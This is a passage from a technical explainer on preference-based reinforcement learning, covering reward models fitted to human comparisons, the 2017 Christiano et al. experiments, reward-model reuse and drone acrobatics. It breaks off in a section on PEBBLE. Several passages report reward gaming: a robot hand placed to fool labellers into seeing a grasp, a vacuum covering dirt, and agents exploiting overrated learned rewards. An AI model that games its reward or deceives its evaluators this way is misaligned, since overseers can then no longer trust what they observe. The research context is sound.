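# Preference-based reinforcement learning as a pipeline: collecting comparisons of trajectories, fitting a reward and training a policy

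## Trajectories, comparisons and the three stages

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from human judgments about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to accumulate a numerical reward that arrives after each action. In the preference-based version, nobody supplies those rewards. Instead, a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand times, and an algorithm uses these choices to try to produce behaviour the person would approve of. Researchers have applied the idea to tasks including handing over a bottle with a robot arm, playing video games and summarising text.

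### A walking robot

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning in general, and a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk can illustrate it. At every time step the robot is in some *state* (its joint angles, the speed of each limb, the height of its torso) and takes an *action* (a torque at each joint). Its *policy* is the function, now usually a neural network, that picks the action given the state. Running the policy from a standing start produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions until the run ends. A *segment*, or clip, is a short stretch of a trajectory, often one or two seconds of video.

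The textbook setting, which Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, lay out before departing from it, adds a reward function $r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the robot this might be the distance it covers in that step minus a charge for energy. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size. The *value* of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the return that the robot can expect from there:

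$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big)$$

The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed to $a$ and all later actions chosen by the policy. The *advantage* is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose the robot is in mid-stride with its left foot in the air, and from that state its policy collects 10 on average. If planting the foot ahead of the body leads to an average of 11, and holding it up leads to a fall and an average of 4, the advantages are +1 and −6. An action can have a low reward but a high Q-value. Swinging a leg forward uses energy and covers no ground, so its reward may be negative, but its Q-value can be high because the robot needs the swing to take its next step.

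### Why ask for comparisons

Writing a reward function $r(s,a)$ for walking is harder than it looks. A robot rewarded only for forward speed may learn to throw itself forward and fall. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why rewards are hard to design. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, a reward usually has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and the two are hard to balance. Third, some outcomes deserve an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer must decide how to weight them before knowing what behaviour the weights will produce.

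Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the arbitrary finite penalty with a published model of cancer treatment that scored the patient's death as −60. There is no medical basis for that exact number, but a doctor who would never defend it can still judge which of two courses of treatment went better. Comparisons do not remove the trade-off between aims. If one treatment shrinks the tumour more and the other is less toxic, a doctor forced to choose makes the trade-off case by case. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore let some pairs remain incomparable.

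An expert can also demonstrate the task, so that nobody has to write a reward by hand. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. This works when an expert can perform the task, but hardly anyone can control a two-legged robot joint by joint. *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, considers an even harder case, swarms of small robots, where the designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. The designer can still recognise when one attempt is better than another.

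People are asked to compare two clips, rather than give each a mark out of ten, partly because comparing is easier, although marks contain more information. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgments easier than absolute ones and varied less when making them, partly because they did not have to hold a scale in working memory, where it tends to drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

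Comparisons can also be easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a *synthetic labeller*, a program that answers from a known reward function, so human inconsistency played no part. One version of their algorithm learned from the exact total reward of each clip, and another learned only from which clip had the higher total. On simulated robots the comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict by regression. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, which removed the problem of scale, neither version won consistently. Wirth and colleagues point to one robot experiment in which a mixture of comparisons and numerical marks did better than either alone, but they add that the question needs more tests with human subjects.

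Comparing two trajectories only requires a person to watch what happened. Comparing two actions, such as torques applied to a robot in mid-stride, requires foreseeing how the rest of the walk would go under each, and comparing two states, such as postures, poses much the same problem. Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences arguably the least demanding kind for the expert, as well as the most widely used. However, the algorithm then has to work out which of the many states and actions in a trajectory led to the preference.

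### What each stage takes in and hands on

The work of getting from a clumsy robot to a walking one divides into three stages.

1. Collecting comparisons takes in trajectories and hands on labelled pairs. Something has to choose which two segments, or which two whole trajectories, to put in front of a labeller; each such request is a *query*. The answer goes into a dataset as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $\mu$ records the verdict.
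2. Aggregation takes in the labelled pairs and hands on a single *scoring function*, which can also rate behaviour that nobody has labelled. The pairs may come from one person or from several whose judgments need pooling. When the scoring function gives a number to each step, it is a *reward model*.
3. Policy extraction takes in the scoring function, together with either the environment or a store of recorded behaviour, and hands on a policy that scores well.

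The middle stage exists mainly because human attention is limited. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times an hour, while a person needs several seconds to judge one pair of clips. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the agent relied on the reward model for the rest.

Algorithms differ in the order of the stages, how often they repeat them, and whether they merge two of them. Repeating the stages helps because early trajectories can be uninformative. In a walking task, for example, the first policy mostly falls over, and comparisons between falls reveal little about what a good stride looks like. The general scheme in the survey by Wirth and colleagues is therefore a loop in which the current policy generates trajectories, the expert compares some of them, and the algorithm refits its scoring function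 and derives a new policy, which generates the next trajectories. The survey also allows for a single pass over existing data.

### From labels to rewards

The usual way to turn labels into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's estimate at one step, and add up the estimates within each clip:

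$$R^1 = \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t), \qquad R^2 = \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)$$

The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip is then

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp(R^1)}{\exp(R^1) + \exp(R^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R^1 - R^2)\big)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, just as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between two Elo ratings. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first clip's sum rises further above the second's. Bewley and colleagues divide the difference by a temperature $\beta$, which sets how noisy the labeller is; the formula above has $\beta = 1$.

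The formula combines a model of human error with the *partial-return assumption*, that a labeller judges a segment by the sum of its rewards. Under this assumption, the labeller ignores when in the segment something good happens and what would have happened after the segment ended. Some later methods reject this assumption.

Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predicted probabilities match the actual answers. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the dataset:

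$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1) \ln \hat P + \mu(2) \ln\big(1 - \hat P\big) \Big)$$

Here $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip of the pair.

If the labeller chose the first clip, $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$. These values are swapped if the labeller chose the second. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as $\mu(1) = \mu(2) = 1/2$ and threw out pairs that the labeller could not compare.

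In this example, the reward model currently gives the three steps of robot clip A rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which sum to 2.0, and the three steps of clip B rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 1.0. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.389$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.718$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) \approx 0.731$. If the person prefers A, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.313$. If the person prefers B, it is $-\ln 0.269 \approx 1.313$. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813. With a temperature of 2, the same sums would give a probability of 0.622, and with a temperature of 0.5 they would give 0.881.

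Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, and the gradient with respect to the reward at any one step of the first clip is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial\, \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} = \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu(1)$$

The loss depends on the individual rewards only through each clip's sum, so the gradient is the same for every step within a clip and has the opposite sign in the other clip. If the person preferred A, the gradient is $0.731 - 1 = -0.269$ for each step of A and $+0.269$ for each step of B. If the rewards were independent parameters, an update with step size 0.1 would raise all three rewards in A by about 0.027 and lower all three in B by the same amount, increasing the predicted probability that A is preferred from 0.731 to 0.762.

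Suppose the person preferred A because the robot stumbled at the second step of clip B. The label doesn't record that reason, so fitting to it pushes down the rewards for the good first and third steps of B as hard as the reward for the stumble. Wirth and colleagues call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) still lists it as a general challenge for methods that learn from whole trajectories. The approach can still work because a single network, fitted to all the labels at once, outputs all the rewards. Stumbles turn up mostly in losing clips and ordinary steps turn up in both, so over many labels the pushes on ordinary steps roughly cancel and those on stumbles add up.

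That averaging needs enough labels and enough variety, and it can go wrong if something irrelevant accompanies the stumbles. The starting point of a clip is one such confounder, because a robot that starts upright will tend to look better than one that starts halfway to the ground, whatever either does next. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm able to handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states. The method in Christiano and colleagues' experiments learned even though the segments generally began from different states, which makes each comparison harder to interpret.

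Labels leave a second thing open. Add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step, and a clip of $k_1$ steps gains $k_1 c$ while a clip of $k_2$ steps gains $k_2 c$. The difference that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$R^1 - R^2 + (k_1 - k_2)\,c$$

For clips of equal length the last term vanishes. With $c = 1$ the sums in the example become 5.0 and 4.0, and the probability is still 0.731. No quantity of comparisons between equally long clips can therefore determine the constant. For clips of unequal length the constant does change the prediction, and by a lot. Say the sums are again 2.0 and 1.0, but the second clip has only two steps:

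| Constant added to each step | Sum, three-step clip | Sum, two-step clip | Probability of preferring the three-step clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.500 |
| −2 | −4.0 | −3.0 | 0.269 |

The constant does not affect the policy if every run lasts equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total. It can affect the policy if a run ends when the robot falls. With a large positive constant, the robot does well merely by staying upright, and with a large negative one, its best plan may be to fall at once. Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation because the labels do not determine the constant. They also removed runs of variable length, for a different reason: ending a run when the robot falls leaks information about the task that should come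 only from the human. They replaced the early ending with a penalty. Bewley and colleagues allow trajectories of different lengths in their formula, and they fix the constant by requiring either the lowest or the highest estimated return to be zero, so that all the estimates share a sign.

### Before 2017

The early algorithms already contained all three stages, though they fitted very different things to the comparisons. In the 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the algorithm fits an estimate of the policy's return, and the robot uses that estimate to search on its own for the next policy to demonstrate. The estimate needs no hand-made features because the algorithm sorts the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each. The algorithm learns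 a weight for each cluster by requiring the preferred trajectory to beat the other by a margin of 1, with a penalty for falling short. (The worked example meets that margin exactly, so the penalty would be zero, where the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313.) In a simulated maze, with a fixed rule acting as the expert, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when the search relied on the expert's rankings alone. Between one demonstration and the next, it tried about 70 policies that the expert never had to look at.

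This estimate gives zero weight to clusters the robot has not yet visited, so it gives no credit for discovering anything new. The 2011 method compensated for this with a bonus for diversity. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced the bonus with a more principled rule. It considers all the weightings that fit the rankings so far and picks the policy that maximizes the expected score, after the expert's answer, of the better of the new demonstration and the current best. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems, a car that has to rock its way out of a valley ("mountain car") and a model of cancer treatment.

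Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, inferred a probability distribution over policies from preferences, without fitting a reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and, shown two short trajectories from the same starting state, prefers the one that looks more like what that policy would have done. They chose the queries that would shift the distribution most. On mountain car, 50 such queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. The gain was much smaller on two other tasks, one of which needed only about 25 random queries, and all the answers came from a simulated expert that followed the model's own assumptions. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained classifiers instead of learning a reward or a distribution over policies. Their algorithm tries each available action in a state, follows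 the current policy from there, and compares the resulting trajectories to get preferences between the actions. It then trains one classifier for every pair of actions, and the new policy takes the action that wins the classifiers' vote.

The survey by Wirth and colleagues sorts this work by what the algorithm learns. The method of Wilson and colleagues learns a policy directly, that of Fürnkranz and colleagues learns a model of which action is preferred to which, and both methods by Akrour and colleagues learn a numerical utility. Much of this work depended on features designed in advance, on a known model of how the environment responds, or on policies with few parameters. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted features with a deep neural network and showed people short clips instead of whole trajectories. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and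 colleagues had, with less than ten times as much human labour.

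## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: three stages running at once

In the general loop that Wirth and colleagues describe, the stages run one after another, so labelling and policy training never overlap. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, ran all three stages at the same time as separate processes. The policy process sends trajectories to the labelling process, which sends comparisons to the reward process. The reward process keeps refitting the reward model and sends the latest parameters back to the policy process. The drawback is that the policy always learns from a reward that is still changing, and several of the design choices below address that problem.

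### What the labeller sees

For the simulated robots, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. For Atari games it lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Labellers needed a while to understand the situation even in very short clips, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way. An average answer took three to five seconds.

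The labeller could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". Later evidence supports offering the last two options. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of synthetic labeller in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of algorithm. On the harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, labellers that could declare a tie or skip a poor pair were more useful than one that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

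The contractors who did most of the labelling knew nothing about the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked them to choose the clip in which "better things happen". For Atari games, the contractors first had to play for five minutes. They were told to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. This asked them to judge clips the way the partial-return assumption supposes people do. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, they were told to treat being near for half the clip and far for the other half as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A sum of per-step rewards can express that preference only if the penalty grows faster than the distance.

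### Three reward models and an allowance for mistakes

Christiano and colleagues used an *ensemble* of three networks as the reward model. They trained each network on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared more than once and others not at all. They rescaled each network's output separately and used the average as the reward.

A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred or a few thousand labels without learning what they have in common. Christiano and colleagues therefore held back a fraction $1/e$ of the data (about 37%) from each network. They penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the loss on this held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

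They also changed the Bradley-Terry formula. In its plain form, the chance of an "incorrect" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. People press the wrong key at some constant rate, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which turns the predicted probability $\hat P$ into

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

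This number never falls below 0.05 or rises above 0.95. If the reward model scores one clip 10 points above the other and the labeller picks the lower one, the plain formula gives a loss of 10.0, and the gradient on each step's reward is almost exactly 1, the largest a single label can produce. With the allowance, the loss is about 3.0 and the gradient is about 0.0008, so a mistaken label on an obvious pair barely changes the reward model. A correct label also has little effect when it contradicts a confident but wrong reward model, so correcting that model requires other pairs whose predicted scores are closer.

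### Which pairs, and how many

The algorithm sampled ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show the labeller. Each of the three networks predicted which clip the labeller would prefer, and the algorithm showed the labeller the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107, and a label will show which network is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, and a label probably adds little. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, because they wanted to choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

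Labels arrived at a falling rate. On the robot tasks a quarter of them came at the very beginning, from clips of an untrained policy moving at random. On Atari the first 500 did. In the Atari runs, the rate after $T$ frames was then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times 10^6}{T + 5\times 10^6}$$

so it halved by 5 million frames and fell to a tenth by 45 million. The schedule was a compromise between having a good reward model early and still having labels left when the agent reached new situations. Lee and colleagues later tested schedules on PEBBLE, a 2021 descendant of this algorithm. With the total number of labels fixed, neither a falling nor a rising rate gave a big gain over a constant one in most environments.

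On Atari, the reward process looped continuously over only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight as the total grew. The reward model also trained for 200 passes over the initial labels before the policy started learning, because the policy might have irreversibly learned bad behavior from an untrained reward model.

### Learning from a reward that keeps moving

Once the reward model gives each step a reward, any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle train the policy. Christiano and colleagues preferred on-policy methods because these cope better with a changing reward. On-policy methods learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard it. Off-policy methods store old experience for reuse, and the stored rewards come from outdated versions of the reward model unless the algorithm recalculates them, as PEBBLE does.

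For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which learns to estimate the value of each state and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate. For the robots, they used *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They kept the standard settings for both, except that they adjusted the bonus TRPO gives for random action. TRPO relies on small updates to keep the policy random enough to explore, but when the reward is changing, the policy may stop exploring before the reward model improves.

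### Results on robots and games

The robot experiments used eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, from balancing a pole to making a four-legged "ant" walk. The agent trained on labels never saw the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues used to measure the results. They compared one run with 700 human labels against runs with 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and against ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

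With 700 labels the algorithm nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although its progress was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels it slightly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward favours any behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, so the agent gets guidance sooner than it would from the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, while the others average five runs, and one of the paper's authors labelled the clips for two of the tasks.

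The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven games and hid the on-screen score so that the network could not read the reward from it. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the algorithm matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level on Seaquest and Qbert with more training, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never reached it. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed the gap between human and synthetic labels to labelling errors, to contractors who judged differently within one run, and to uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels in a few parts of the game.

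Human judgment made a large difference in two of the games, hurting the agent in Qbert and helping it in Enduro. In Qbert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the score.

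The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues tried three. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in under an hour. They also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg from 800 queries, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, though changes in the game's background confused it. They labelled these comparisons themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor built from height and other quantities. The robot trained on that reward flipped much less gracefully than the one trained from comparisons.

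Christiano and colleagues saw little point in cutting the number of labels much further because the cost of labelling was already comparable to the cost of computing. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine, at roughly \$25. Its 5,000 or so labels took about five hours, which came to about \$36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the labels would have cut the total from about \$61 to \$43. The saving would be larger for a task that needs an expert's time.

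### Taking the algorithm apart

Christiano and colleagues also changed one component at a time, using 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Replacing clips with single time steps, which they tried only on the robots, made performance much worse. Matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons.

When random queries replaced disagreement-based ones, performance on some tasks unexpectedly improved. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, stopped choosing queries by ensemble disagreement after finding that it was no better than choosing at random and slowed updates to the reward model. Lee and colleagues, however, later tested PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task and found that disagreement clearly beat random choice, even when the labeller could declare ties and did so more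 often on disagreement-based queries.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal, and plotted the clips each selection rule chose alongside the places the current policy visited. Both random and disagreement-based selection mostly picked clips from places the policy no longer went. Labels on these clips may improve the reward model overall, but they do little to help the current policy learn. Choosing only recent clips led to much faster learning. On simulated walking tasks, drawing even 20% of the queries from the agent's whole history made the results worse.

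This explanation works well for algorithms that store a long history and draw queries from all of it, but less well for the 2017 result, because Christiano and colleagues already drew their candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour. Why choosing queries by disagreement hurt performance on some of their tasks is still unclear.

### The endless rally

The ablation most relevant to the order of the stages collected all the labels at the start, from the untrained policy, then fitted the reward model and trained the policy. The Atari version did badly even though it had 5,000 labels, compared with 5,500 for the full algorithm. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it returned the ball the same way over and over in rallies that could go on indefinitely.

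Christiano and colleagues explain this by the change in what the agent encounters as it learns. An untrained Pong player mostly misses the ball, so its clips contain many lost points and few won ones. A reward model fitted to them can learn that missing is bad without learning much about scoring. A policy that never misses then earns close to the maximum learned reward. The policy can play long rallies only later, when labelling has stopped, so no comparisons of those rallies can correct the reward model. In the full algorithm, labelling continues, and a labeller would sooner or later compare a rally with a clip in which the agent wins the point, and prefer the winning clip.

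Christiano and colleagues conclude from this that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with policy training. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the labels have to cover the kinds of behaviour the policy will reach. Asking during training ensures much of that coverage, because the clips come from the policy's current behaviour. Labels gathered beforehand from varied, competent play might also provide it, but this experiment used random play, which is about the least informative choice.

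Collecting comparisons during training also lets people change what they ask for. In the online version of *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare a robot's attempts on criteria they describe in their own words. They make new comparisons after each policy update, and the criteria may change as the robot becomes more capable.

However, new labels cannot correct a fault that the labeller cannot see. OpenAI's announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the labellers judge depth.

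### Training a new agent on an old reward

A run produces both a policy and a reward model. If the reward model has captured what the labellers wanted, it should be usable for training a new policy from scratch. Anyone could then switch to a better learning algorithm or a larger network without paying for the labels again.

Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models on nine Atari games. Their algorithm was similar to the 2017 one, but the agent first imitated recorded human play and then learned with an off-policy method. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted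 reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. When labelling continued during training, such failures were temporary, because a labeller could mark the behaviour down as soon as it became common.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied the problem more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, and the new agent that trains on the frozen model the *relearner*. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons in every run. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They did ten runs for each setting and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model.

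With more training, the sampler improved but the relearners got worse. To find out why, McKinney and colleagues examined the clips used to fit each reward model. With 8 million steps, the sampler learned to run well early, so almost all of the labelled clips showed fast running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good. They hypothesize that a reward model fitted mostly to good running is unreliable on bad running, which is where a new agent has to begin. The sampler avoided this problem because the reward model was learning about bad running while the sampler was still running badly.

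The result qualifies the argument for online labels. Asking about the current policy's behaviour is efficient for that policy, but it also concentrates the labels on what a good policy does. The restriction to recent clips that helped Hu and colleagues' agents might therefore produce reward models that are even harder to reuse, though neither study tested that.

A second experiment, in a small grid world, suggests that using an ensemble of reward networks is a partial remedy. The agent earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. Samplers rarely visited the other room, so few labels described it, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly assigned high rewards there. Some relearners trained on single networks did much better than their samplers, but almost as many scored close to zero. With an ensemble of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.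 The five networks tend to make different mistakes in unfamiliar places, and averaging their outputs reduces the errors. The ensemble hardly changed how well the samplers did, so testing only the samplers would not reveal the benefit.

McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that what helps there may not help at a larger scale. In another small grid world, training the sampler for longer did not hurt the relearners. But the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues show the same failure in harder settings. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also report the general pattern, in which training against a faulty learned reward drives a policy towards behaviour that is unlike anything in the reward model's data and has high predicted reward but low true reward. Researchers later measured this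 kind of over-optimisation in detail in language models.

McKinney and colleagues argue that an algorithm has not really learned a reward function if the learned reward cannot train a new agent. They see such an algorithm as a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a useful intermediate step. Someone who wants only a robot that does backflips can accept that and discard the reward model after training. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to treat the reward model as a record of what people want.

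### Teaching a drone to loop

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used an online procedure similar to the 2017 one to teach a small quadrotor drone to fly vertical loops. Their algorithm alternates between the stages instead of running them in parallel. It trains the policy in a simulator with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an on-policy method, then collects a few labels on 1.25-second clips, refits the reward models and repeats. A person looked at 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

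The main change concerns the ensemble, here five networks. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between the networks to choose queries, and Merk and colleagues also built it into the preference formula. They treat the reward at each step as a normal distribution, whose mean $r_{\text{mean}}$ and standard deviation $r_{\text{std}}$ come from the five predictions. Assuming that the steps are independent, a clip's total reward is also normally distributed, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ given by

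$$m = \sum_t r_{\text{mean}}(o_t,a_t), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sum_t r_{\text{std}}(o_t,a_t)^2}$$

where $o_t$ is the drone's observation at step $t$. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then the chance that a draw from its distribution beats a draw from clip 2's:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Take two three-step clips with totals of 2.0 and 1.0. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the labeller prefers the first, however well the networks agree. The new formula gives 0.979 if the networks' predictions at each step have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.658 if the standard deviation is 1.0. The model's uncertainty thus plays the role that the labeller's inconsistency plays in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the networks agreed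 perfectly, the new formula would predict every answer with certainty, so Merk and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the average standard deviation near a small target value.

Disagreement among the networks also encourages exploration. At each step the policy receives the average predicted reward plus the absolute value of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation. This bonus is never negative and averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the drone earns more reward by trying manoeuvres for which the networks' predictions still differ. Before each refit, the algorithm tests the networks on the newest labels and restarts the worst one from scratch, which keeps the five from becoming too alike.

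To measure the effect of each part, Merk and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic labels based on a reward they wrote by hand. They compared their method with PPO trained directly on that reward and with a standard preference-based PPO, and repeated the test on a simulated walking robot. The table gives the best average score over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Version | Drone loops | Walking robot |
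|---|---|---|
| PPO with the true reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Standard preference-based PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| With uncertainty in the preference formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| With restarts as well (the full method) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

On the drone, the full method reached 88.4% of the score that PPO got from the hand-written reward, against 55.2% for the standard version. Merk and colleagues credit most of the gain to the new formula and the exploration bonus. That is true for the walking robot, but on the drone the bonus made results much worse until they added the restarts. The ranking of the drone results is suggestive at best, because each version had three runs and the standard deviations were large.

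The person who labelled the pairs had also written the reward, yet the labels and the reward agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because people judge a manoeuvre's smoothness and timing as a whole, which is hard to write as a sum of per-step terms. Part of the gap may also arise because a viewer cannot see rotation rates or energy use, and because the camera angle affects their judgment. With only one labeller, the experiment cannot distinguish a bad reward from inconsistent answers.

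The policies trained in simulation then flew a real 220-gram drone with no further training. All four kinds flew continuous loops, whether they were trained on the hand-written reward, on synthetic labels with the standard method, on synthetic labels with the new method, or on human labels. The flights show that policies trained from preferences can transfer from simulation to hardware, but not that the new method works better than the standard one. For the last test, Merk and colleagues wrote no reward and trained the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight using only human comparisons and the same settings as before. The real drone flew that too.

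## PEBBLE, 2021: stages that take turns and experience that is relabelled

On-policy learning, as in the 2017 experiments and on the drone, protects the policy from out-of-date rewards, but it takes a lot of experience. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue that it also takes a lot of labels, because a policy that learns slowly needs feedback for longer. Their algorithm stores all the agent's experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. Whenever the reward changes, the algorithm relabels the stored experience with the new reward. It also lets the agent explore before the first query.

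### One round after another

The 2017 algorithm could change the reward at any moment, but PEBBLE changes it only at fixed points:

1. The agent explores for about 10,000 steps without labels, learning from a bonus for unfamiliar states.
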